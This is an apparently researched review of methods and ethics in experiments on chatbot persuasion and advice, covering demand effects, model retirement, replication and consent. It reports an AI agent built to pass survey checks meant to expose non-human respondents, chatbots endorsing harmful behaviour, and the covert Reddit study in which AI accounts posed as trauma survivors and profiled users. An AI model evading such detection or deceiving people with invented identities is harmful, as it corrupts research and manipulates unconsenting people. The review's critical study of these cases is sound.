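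Measuring behaviour can reduce demand effects if participants have to give up something they value. In their experiments with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more than three times as effective as the humans at raising real donations to Save the Children. Most people would not give away money just to help a scientist. Yet one of the tasks most sensitive to weak nudges in de Quidt and colleagues' study was a game in which people decide how much real money to share with a stranger. Donating a little of a study bonus is also a cheap way to look good. Time spent chatting is an even weaker safeguard, since Orne's volunteers added up digits for five hours. Self-reports of behaviour are weaker still, and politeness may be one reason why 59.5% of people in Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group reported following a chatbot's advice.

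Measuring the outcome in a survey that seems unrelated to the experiment is probably the most convincing defence against demand effects. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had Americans talk to chatbots that posed as supporters of either party. At least four weeks later, they invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey, and 82% took part. Nearly all the effects had gone. The original answers may have been partly a performance for the researchers, or a real change in attitude may have worn off. An equally disguised survey the day after the experiment would help to distinguish between these explanations.

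### Answers written by an AI

All these defences assume that a person is answering. Westwood (2025) challenged that assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* by building an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. According to the abstract, as quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), the agent got past instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents, with a success rate of 99.8%. Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person.

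Showing that an agent can do this doesn't show that many already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the case and conflates distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet". Both replies have authors with ties to Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the matter, and the "not yet" finding can go out of date within months. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an older problem, an international trade in which people swap tips for getting into surveys and buy and sell worker account IDs.

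Genuine participants who use AI to write their responses are a more immediate concern for chatbot researchers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran all of their participants' writing through a detection program, which flagged 92 of the 1,500 people (6.1%). The rate was 0.7% among those who had written fewer than 50 words and 18.7% among those who had written more than 200. Short texts may be harder to classify, but people also have more reason to use AI for a long writing task than a short one. Own-problem conversations, which require a written account and many rounds of chat, are therefore the most vulnerable of the three designs. AI-written responses would also do the most damage in this design, because the AI would have to invent a personal problem and researchers would be studying how one chatbot responds to a problem made up by another.

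The damage depends on how the AI answers. If a share $s$ of respondents are AIs and the treatment shifts their answers by $\tau_{\text{AI}}$, the study estimates:

$$(1-s)\,\tau+s\,\tau_{\text{AI}}$$

Suppose the true effect on humans is 10 points and 6% of respondents are AIs. If the AIs ignore the treatment, the estimate falls to 9.4. If they infer the hypothesis and report a shift of 20 points, it rises to 10.6. With 30% AIs, the two estimates would be 7 and 13. A language model trained on many psychology papers could be better than any of Orne's students at being a "good subject", one who works out the hypothesis and gives answers that support it.

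Excluding the flagged participants from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data made little difference to the reduction from disclosing the chatbot's goal, which went from 6.8 to 7.2 points. This is reassuring about that experiment, but most of the suspicious text came from the chat itself, so who was excluded depended on behaviour after the treatment had begun.

Other countermeasures have limits. Like Hackenburg and colleagues before them, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr screened recruits by asking what they would change about the world and having a language model judge whether the answer was coherent. This catches people who type nonsense, but an AI would pass easily. Blocking copy and paste slows cheating, but people can still retype a reply, and it doesn't stop an AI agent that does the typing itself. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* presents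 survey platforms with strong quality controls as a safeguard. Checking identity documents makes it harder for one person to run many accounts, but it only establishes who owns an account, not who or what is writing the answers.

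## Changing models and the replication of results

Researchers can still buy aspirin to repeat an old trial of it, but they can repeat an experiment with GPT-4o only until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the last dated versions of that chat model. If researchers can't give new participants the same treatment, even honest answers from real people are of limited use for checking the original result.

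### What the treatment consists of

The name "GPT-4o" describes only part of what participants encounter in a study that uses it as the chatbot. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues on affirming and neutral chatbots show what else participants encounter.

| Part of the treatment | Ibrahim and colleagues | How it can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (one fixed, dated version of the model) | GPT-4o of 20 November 2024 | The company retires it or moves the product to another |
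| System prompt (hidden instructions) | Different instructions for each chatbot | Companies rewrite the prompts of their own products |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, replies of up to 1,000 tokens | Newer models may not accept the same settings |
| Memory | None between sessions | Products start to recall earlier conversations |
| Interface | 7 to 20 turns per session in the three-week study | Products add voice, labels or warnings |

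Temperature controls how much chance enters into the wording. A language model builds a reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$, and the software picks one at random with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first one 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and near 0 practically always.

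According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, and customers can't turn off the reasoning it does before it answers. Researchers who move a study to that model can't control settings that earlier studies held constant.

Researchers often use models for other parts of an experiment too. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write and to edit the neutral chatbot's replies, so their comparator depends on the model snapshot as much as their treatment does. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, a language model classifies participants as believers or non-believers and writes the sentence that they rate. Changing the model may therefore change both the sample and the sentence being rated.

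### One name, several models

OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", which points to the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying customers. OpenAI replaced the model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A team that used it for an experiment from 1 October to 30 November would have tested three models under one name. If the team had assigned people to both groups throughout, each comparison would still be fair, but the result would be an average over three treatments. If it had run one group in October and the other in November, it could have mistaken a difference caused by a model update for an effect of the treatment.

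These updates can change how persuasive a model is. In the British political experiments of 2025, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

Researchers can avoid most changes to the model they are testing by requesting a dated snapshot. They then know which version they tested, but the public may no longer be using it. A model name without a date offers less protection. For example, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models read images and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations.

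### When a model is retired

OpenAI calls a model active until the company announces its retirement, deprecated from then until the shutdown date, and shut down once it no longer accepts requests through the standard developer interface. After that, some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity by asking the sales team.

The GPT-4o snapshot of 13 May 2024 shut down on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance, but it announced the January shutdown only three months ahead. Preview models can get as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-4.5, one of the more persuasive models in the 2025 political experiments, was a preview model and was withdrawn in July 2025.

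Users can't always easily tell which models will be shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* of April 2026 listed the name "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot behind it, and a customer complained that people had to guess whether the snapshot would be shut down too, which it was. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down with the original model, so a research team can't keep using its chatbot by customising it.

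OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the two later GPT-4o snapshots. The switch may suit a business task such as sorting invoices, but in an experiment it changes the treatment, because the newer model reasons before answering and may flatter people to a different degree or in different words.

### How far studies lag behind products

| Study | Date of the model | Date of the paper | Shutdown |
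|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 13 May 2024 | November 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 20 November 2024 | May 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 9 July 2026 | August 2026 | None announced |

In the first two cases, the model was about 18 months old when the paper came out. Luettgau and colleagues described GPT-4o as one of the most popular consumer models at the time of their study, but the name covered several versions, and they used the oldest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments from January to April 2026, when their snapshot was already more than a year old. They had good reason to keep it, because switching partway would have made their five studies harder to compare.

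The third case shows that a long lag isn't inevitable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested GPT-5.6 Terra with a persuasion procedure from 2025, collected their data within three weeks of the model's release and had a paper two weeks later. This speed is possible for a short survey experiment but not for a study that follows people for months.

In early December 2026, OpenAI's newest general models were GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November. The company also offered GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. The experiments on personal advice by Cheng, Luettgau, Ibrahim and their colleagues all used GPT-4o, which is several generations older.

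### Claims that age and claims that may last

Some findings describe the particular models tested. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, on statements about harmful behaviour, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the replies that took a side, 47% endorsed the behaviour. Companies have since replaced many of those models, and nobody can tell from the paper whether today's models do better or worse. Researchers have to measure such rates again for each generation of models, which is fairly cheap because it requires no participants.

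Other findings are about people, such as whether someone who reads that she did nothing wrong becomes less willing to apologise. This depends on what the reply contains and how people respond to it, so a different model that wrote much the same reply should have much the same effect. In the vignette experiments, neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author detectably changed how far people followed the verdict, which is some reason to expect the effect to persist when the model changes.

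It is useful to separate findings about how often a chatbot affirms people from findings about what affirmation does to them, but the effects of affirmation can change too. A later model may affirm people more skilfully, with better arguments or with details from last month's conversations. Somebody who has read a dozen news stories about flattering chatbots may also discount praise that would have convinced her in 2024. A claim such as "ChatGPT makes people less willing to apologise" depends on both kinds of finding, so it can become outdated as soon as a new model changes how often the product affirms people.

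An experiment can also become less realistic as models change. Cheng and colleagues argued that their affirming chatbot was realistic because it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, including GPT-5. OpenAI shuts down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. If current models are less sycophantic, the experiment will still show what affirmation can do, but it will resemble ordinary use less closely.

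### Why more participants cannot replace more models

A study with one chatbot can estimate that chatbot's effect very precisely and still say little about chatbots in general. Suppose that the true effects of different models vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_M$. Researchers test $M$ of them on $N$ participants in total, half of them in the control group, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of $s$. The variance of the estimated average effect is then roughly

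$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{4s^2}{N}$$

The first term is uncertainty about models and the second is ordinary sampling error. Recruiting more people shrinks only the second.

This example uses a 100-point opinion scale with $s=20$ and $\sigma_M=3$. A spread of 3 points is plausible because the average effect in the 2025 political experiments was 1.2 points for the smallest model and 10.5 for GPT-4.5.

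| Models | Participants | Variance from models | Variance from sampling | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 1.6 | ±6.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.16 | ±5.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | ±3.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.16 | ±2.0 |

Increasing the number of participants tenfold with one model narrows the margin of error by only half a point, while spreading the original 1,000 people over five models nearly halves the margin. The one-model study with 10,000 people would also look far more certain than it is, because its published interval of ±0.8 points would reflect only the sampling error.

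The table is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that researchers know how much models vary. In practice, they have to estimate this from the few models they tested. With five models and 1,000 people, accounting for this uncertainty widens the margin from ±3.6 to about ±5. Models from the same company are also likely to resemble each other, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated models.

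In the last row of the table, the average effect is known to within 2 points, but the effect of a new model from the same range could still differ from that estimate by about 6 points, or by more if models are changing in a consistent direction. Testing several models is useful mainly because it shows researchers how much the effect varies, and so how far they can trust the result after the next release.

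One model is enough for a study that is only about one product in one month. Some studies fit that description, but few have titles that narrow.

Hackenburg and colleagues used several models in their petition experiments, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effects were broadly consistent across models, so the rise in signatures is much less likely to have been specific to one of them. Although GPT-4.1 shuts down on the same day as GPT-4o, another team could still rerun much of the study with whichever of the other models remain available.

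Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model and name this as a limitation. They say they deliberately used a single strong persuader, because an AI label can only reduce persuasion if the chatbot persuades people in the first place. That makes sense for a first test, although a label might work differently with a chatbot that argues less well.

### What a replication requires

A direct replication repeats a study with new participants but the same procedure and materials. For Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, that means using the same four example conflicts, the same request to describe the situation in as much detail as possible, and the same opening line from the chatbot ("What can I help with?"). The chatbot also needs the same hidden instructions, including the one to thank participants after eight turns and send them to the next page. The team published all of this. But a direct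 replication also needs GPT-4o, and other researchers won't have ordinary access to it from mid-January 2027.

The vignette experiments avoid this problem because their treatment is sixteen fixed texts, which anyone can show to new participants in ten years. So vignettes, the least lifelike of the three designs, are the easiest to repeat exactly, and conversations about people's own problems are the hardest. Experiments on models with openly available weights fall in between, because researchers can keep a copy of the model.

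When a model is no longer available, the best option is usually a conceptual replication, which tests the same claim with a different model, procedure or measure. Researchers can keep it close to the original study by matching the original chatbot's behavior. Before recruiting participants, they could check that the new chatbot endorses users about as often as the old one did and writes replies of similar length. Ibrahim and colleagues used three checks that would also work here. They tested the models before the study, had a language model grade a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how validating or challenging the chatbot had been.

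A successful conceptual replication is stronger evidence than a successful exact repeat, since the claim has held under new conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the original result may have been a fluke, the new chatbot may have behaved differently, or people may have changed.

### Repeating the conspiracy study

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) has the best replication record in this field, but nobody can now request the model it used, GPT-4 Turbo, in the usual way. OpenAI shut down some GPT-4 Turbo snapshots in March 2026 and the last one in October. In the study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each described a theory they believed and their reasons, and a model condensed this into one statement. They rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100, argued with the chatbot and rated it again.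 Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same team repeated the conversation on GPT-4 and then on GPT-5.2. An independent team tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). Ballot and colleagues recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. The treatment groups discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy belief with the chatbot, while the control group discussed their experiences with the fire department.

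| Experiment | Model | Average fall in belief | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2026), first | GPT-4 | 10.9 points, from 80.5 | No control group |
| Costello and colleagues (2026), second | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 points, from 80.5 | Fall of 1.4 points |
| Ballot and colleagues, chatbot presented as AI | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 7.1 points | Rise of 0.8 points |

Belief fell by about 14% of its starting level with GPT-4 and 18% with GPT-5.2. Two teams have found the effect, and it has appeared with models from two companies, though it has tended to be smaller than in 2024. Two further experiments, by teams that overlap with the original one, had similar results. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found a substantial reduction among 1,224 believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*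 (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a person.

GPT-5.2's effect was 3.7 points larger than GPT-4's. If people's changes varied about as much in both experiments, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.5 to 7. The newer model may not be the reason for the difference, because nobody was randomly assigned to one model or the other, and the second experiment also balanced Democrats and Republicans and used a looser definition of a conspiracy belief. The team had planned to compare models within the first experiment, with two versions of Llama, but ran those groups only as a pilot and left them out of the analysis.

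*Just the Facts* gives a plausible reason why the effect persists when the model changes. When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The effect did not detectably change when they told GPT-4 to inform people instead of persuading them, told it to keep its replies short, or told participants that the exchange was a debate, although the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. If relevant counterevidence causes most of the effect, then any model that can supply it should have a similar effect, and the finding may still hold for models that replace GPT-4.

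One result did not replicate. In a preregistered experiment with 955 people, Boissin and colleagues found about the same effect whether the partner was labeled as AI or human. Ballot and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that the supposedly human partner was nearly twice as effective, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). They suggest that the results differed because health is a more personal subject and because the public had become warier of AI by the time they collected their data. If they are right about the second reason, findings can become outdated because people's attitudes change, as well as because the products change.

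Ballot and colleagues also raise another explanation for the gap, which is that the people who remained in the human-label group may have been easier to convince of anything. To make the human partner believable, the researchers invented trainee journalists and social workers, added delays and spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Even so, 87 people said they doubted that their partner was human, and the researchers excluded them. The published figures imply that this was about a third of the group. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would have cut the average fall in the human-label group from about 13 points to 9, and the gap to less than 2. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept, but they did not measure gullibility.

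### When two results only seem to conflict

Cheng and colleagues found that an affirming chatbot made people surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues wondered whether affirmation also makes people think worse of the person they had quarrelled with, which might explain why their participants became less satisfied with their social lives. They tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had talked to the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

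At first sight one of the teams must be wrong. Both used GPT-4o, so a new generation of models can't explain the difference. Nor can rivalry, since two of Cheng's team are co-authors of the later paper. But the experiments had different comparators. Let $A$, $N$ and $C$ be the average answers after talking to an affirming, a neutral and a critical chatbot. Then

$$A-C=(A-N)+(N-C)$$

Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of approving and critical replies, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared only approving and neutral ones. The difference between approving and neutral replies could be very small if criticism causes most of the effect, or if people take a neutral reply as quiet approval, as Cheng and colleagues found they often do.

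In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the effect on willingness to repair was about 0.26 standard deviations, calculated from the published interval. If half of that came from affirmation and half from criticism, each would account for 0.13. Assuming equal groups, the later experiment, with 1,099 people, would have had a little under a 60% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The effect on felt rightness was much larger, at about 0.6, and the later experiment would almost certainly have detected half of that.

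It didn't measure felt rightness, though, which can increase without any increase in blame for the other person. Someone who left her brother off a guest list, for example, may become surer that she had good reasons without thinking any worse of him for being hurt. The two papers therefore differ in both outcome and comparator, and either difference could account for the results.

The null result on perspective-taking is harder to reconcile with the first paper. Cheng and colleagues suggested that affirming replies reduce willingness to repair because they rarely mention the other person's point of view. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their neutral chatbot to present several perspectives, so if this explanation were right, its users should have been better at seeing the other side, but they weren't detectably better. This is the strongest evidence against the explanation so far, though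 it doesn't refute it, because the study could have missed a small effect.

One experiment with all three chatbots and both sets of outcomes would settle most of this. Ibrahim and colleagues have already built the third, a critical chatbot, by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user asks it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

The comparator can also change between studies. Suppose full affirmation raises felt rightness by 1 point over no affirmation, and researchers compare an always-affirming chatbot with an ordinary assistant. If the ordinary assistant affirms half its users, the measured effect will be 0.5 points. If a later version affirms only one in ten, an identical study will measure an effect of 0.9 points. Affirmation would seem almost twice as powerful, even though only the ordinary assistant had changed. A comparator with published instructions is less prone to this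 problem than "the default ChatGPT", but a new model version may respond to the same instructions differently.

### What preregistration brings to light

Ibrahim and colleagues list three departures from their preregistered plan for the three-week study. None looks suspicious, and they show how preregistration is useful once researchers have real data.

The plan required all the main analyses to adjust for participants' answers in the first survey. The researchers left out this adjustment when they analysed whether people preferred advice from the AI or from friends and family. The first survey had asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the two questions didn't measure the same thing. When the researchers included the adjustment anyway, they reached the same conclusion.

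The second change concerns how people differ over time. Let $y_{it}$ be person $i$'s answer in week $t$, and let $S_i$ be 1 for the affirming chatbot and 0 for the neutral one. The planned model was roughly

$$y_{it}=\beta_0+\beta_1S_i+\beta_2t+\beta_3(S_i\times t)+u_i+v_it+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $u_i$ lets each person start higher or lower than average, $v_i$ lets each person change faster or slower than average, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The researchers left out $v_i$, which the plan allowed if the software failed to find a stable solution. This matters little for the estimate of a steady difference between the groups ($\beta_1$), but if people's trends really differ, it usually makes the estimate of whether the gap widens ($\beta_3$) look too certain. The finding that people felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot, compared with the neutral one,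 comes from a model without $v_i$ and deserves some extra caution.

The third departure is a gap in the plan, which didn't specify how to calculate the standardized effect size *d*. For outcomes measured every week, the researchers divided the difference by the standard deviation of participants' averages across weeks. These averages vary less than single answers, so the same difference produces a slightly larger *d*. The 0.37-point shift in preference towards the AI gives a *d* of 0.19 with this method. If single answers had a standard deviation of 2.3, the more common method of dividing by that number would give 0.16.

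The plan is most useful for showing which results were the main tests. The researchers named four primary outcomes: preference for AI advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. Only the first differed significantly between the affirming and neutral chatbots. The title mentions less satisfying human interaction, so a reader who knew only the title would not guess that three of the four main predictions were not supported.

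Ballot and colleagues predicted in writing that a chatbot labelled as AI would be more persuasive than one labelled as human, and found the opposite. Without that record, they could have presented the human label's advantage as what they had expected, and easily rewritten some of the theory in their introduction to fit. They also changed which group served as the baseline in their analysis, disclosed the change, and reported that the original baseline gave consistent results.

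In *Just the Facts*, a preregistered study, fewer recruits than expected held a conspiracy belief, so Costello and colleagues recruited a second wave and based its size partly on the effects in the first. Adding participants after looking at the results raises the risk of a false positive. Here the risk seems small, because the main finding, that the chatbot is much less effective without evidence, isn't borderline. The researchers also state that everything beyond the preregistered regressions, including their analysis of what the chatbot said, is post hoc.

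A preregistration for a chatbot study should also name the model snapshot, the settings and the hidden instructions, and state what the researchers will do if the company retires the model before the last session. If the company gives three months' notice, a study that follows people for six months could lose its chatbot halfway through.

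## Consent and the protection of participants

People who take part in an experiment should know what they are agreeing to, but in chatbot experiments that knowledge can change the result. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that a chatbot had instructions to change their opinions, for example, the chatbot changed them only half as much. Researchers may therefore lose the effect they want to measure if they explain everything in advance, but if they explain less, people join without fully understanding the experiment.

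### What participants normally agree to

Informed consent means that people freely choose to take part after learning about a study's purpose, procedure and risks, and that they can leave at any time. Where ethics committees exist, they review the plan before recruitment starts and check that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the likely benefits. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that such committees are far more common in North America than elsewhere.

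Many chatbot studies withhold some information from participants, which ethicists call partial or incomplete disclosure. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, everyone consented to take part, but nobody learned whether their partner was a person or a machine. Deception goes further and gives participants a false impression. The line between the two is blurry, as in a study where the participating analysts knew they were working with an AI agent but not that it favoured particular choices.

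In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot an incentive that they hid from participants, and an ethics board approved the plan as "authorized deception". At the end, the researchers revealed the incentive and the aim of the research, a step known as debriefing. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, ethics codes allow deception only when honest alternatives are not feasible. Researchers must also debrief the people they deceived and let them withdraw their data.

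### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post replies there. The team's anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a preregistered experiment with three kinds of reply.

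The team's software selected posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each one to a condition. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies to every post, and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher read each comment to check that it was harmless.

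That check let through a comment, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, in which an account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account wrote "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% made first-person claims to an identity or experience. The team also falsely told its profiling model that users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

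The researchers defended the secrecy on grounds of ecological validity. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) quotes their argument that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with a real manipulator.

This criticism is fair for laboratory experiments but applies poorly to r/changemyview. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so posters knew that people were trying to persuade them and had asked for it. They didn't know that the writer was a chatbot with an invented life story, and the earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs had conflicting results on whether people are easier to persuade when they think their partner is human.

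### What the experiment found

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The team concluded that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The human comparison was not randomised, however, and the team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who delete their posts rarely award deltas, dropping them inflated the AI's success rate. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta and the three groups were about equal in size, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to 7%, still more than double the human figure. So the AI probably did better, but it is uncertain by how much. It is also unclear how many deltas reflected lasting changes of mind, because nobody asked the posters again later.

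Profiling was the most intrusive part of the experiment and had no detectable benefit. The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +10, again assuming equal groups.

The team also reported that users never raised the suspicion that its comments were AI-generated. But Ho reports that the team, replying to the forum's members, said Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of its 34 original accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from other members. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the team disclosed them.

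### Objections and consequences

The team contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. On 26 April the moderators told members about the experiment and published their complaint to the university. They wrote that they would have refused permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a moderator who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but would not accept the manipulation of members.

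Researchers who study online communities were just as critical. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before starting a study. She thought the AI's claim to be a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, but admitted that, as a member of an ethics committee, she might not have foreseen that claim.

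The university's committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later distanced itself from the study, saying that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee plans stricter reviews and will coordinate with online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts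 and announced formal legal demands. The researchers eventually apologised, stopped using the data and decided not to publish.

### Can a covert experiment be justified?

Sen and colleagues list the four conditions under which US rules let an ethics board waive consent. The rules did not bind a Swiss team, but the conditions are a useful standard for judging its study.

| Condition for waiving consent | The Reddit experiment |
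|---|---|
| The risk is no more than minimal | The university thought so, while Hurst had doubts because of the invented trauma therapist |
| The waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare | The team profiled people without asking and broke rules they relied on |
| The research is not practicable without the waiver | The team considered secrecy essential, but studies with consent had already found AI very persuasive |
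| Where appropriate, participants get more information afterwards | The team told the moderators, and members heard nearly six weeks later |

The best argument for covert experiments is that manipulators can run such accounts without any review, and platforms and lawmakers need to know how well the accounts work on unsuspecting people. One cautious experiment adds little to what users already face. By the team's count, its accounts wrote 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 posts the forum received each day. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist who criticised the study, also told Ho's newspaper that high social value can justify deception in research.

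Opponents reply that consent not only prevents injury but also lets people decide whether to serve someone else's purposes. An experiment can wrong a person even if it leaves her no worse off. The small number of posts is also reassuring only if a single team is posting. If fifty teams made the same calculation, a forum could lose the trust between people that made it worth studying.

The two sides disagree most about what "not practicable" means. The researchers could argue that asking for consent would have ended the study, and the moderators have confirmed that it would have. But if researchers could skip consent whenever people were likely to refuse, the consent requirement would protect only people who would have agreed anyway.

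The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission without telling members about the experiment. The posters would have been just as unaware, and the experiment just as realistic. Hurst would have required this permission, plus a debriefing after which people could withdraw their data. The experiment on r/changemyview was not defensible, but a covert experiment on those terms, without false claims of trauma or secret profiling, seems defensible if no other method can answer the question.

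### Experiments inside products

Companies can experiment on their users much more easily than academics can. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares what they do. Few study designs have higher ecological validity, since people bring their own problems to their usual app at a time they choose. But often the only consent they give is accepting the terms of service.

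The best-known precedent is a Facebook experiment. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw in their News Feeds to test whether this affected what they wrote. The effect was slight, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). The study caused an outcry in 2014, and Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, considered the Reddit experiment worse and said that it "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had filtered posts by people's real friends, whereas the Reddit experiment used invented people.

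A company can reasonably defend running an A/B test without users' consent if it doesn't know which version is better. It is free to give a new version to everyone without asking, and giving it to only half its users exposes fewer people to any harm and gives the company a chance to notice that harm. This defence doesn't cover a company that makes a chatbot more flattering than it thinks wise to see whether users quarrel more with their families.

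AI companies publish some research on their users, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's analyses of chat logs, but none of it tells individual users whether they were part of a comparison. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research considers it likely that companies are running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than academics. This is a suspicion, since the Coalition gives no examples. It proposes transparency rules for all digital experiments on the public, which would also show whether the suspicion is right.

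The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but this only partly protects participants. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a chatbot built for one experiment is probably exempt. Using a commercial assistant in research doesn't make it exempt. Most experiments on AI influence use a commercial model running on a researcher's hidden instructions, which is harder to classify. Even where the duty applies, a company can tell its European customers they are talking to an AI without disclosing what the AI is meant to achieve.

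### Filtering the advice people receive

When participants discuss real problems, consent alone does not protect them from bad advice. Luettgau and colleagues therefore screened every message from GPT-4o before participants saw it. They had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors grade examples of safe and harmful advice, then trained a small language model on the grades. This model was 96% accurate at separating safe examples from harmful ones. Whenever it flagged a message, the software discarded the message and generated another.

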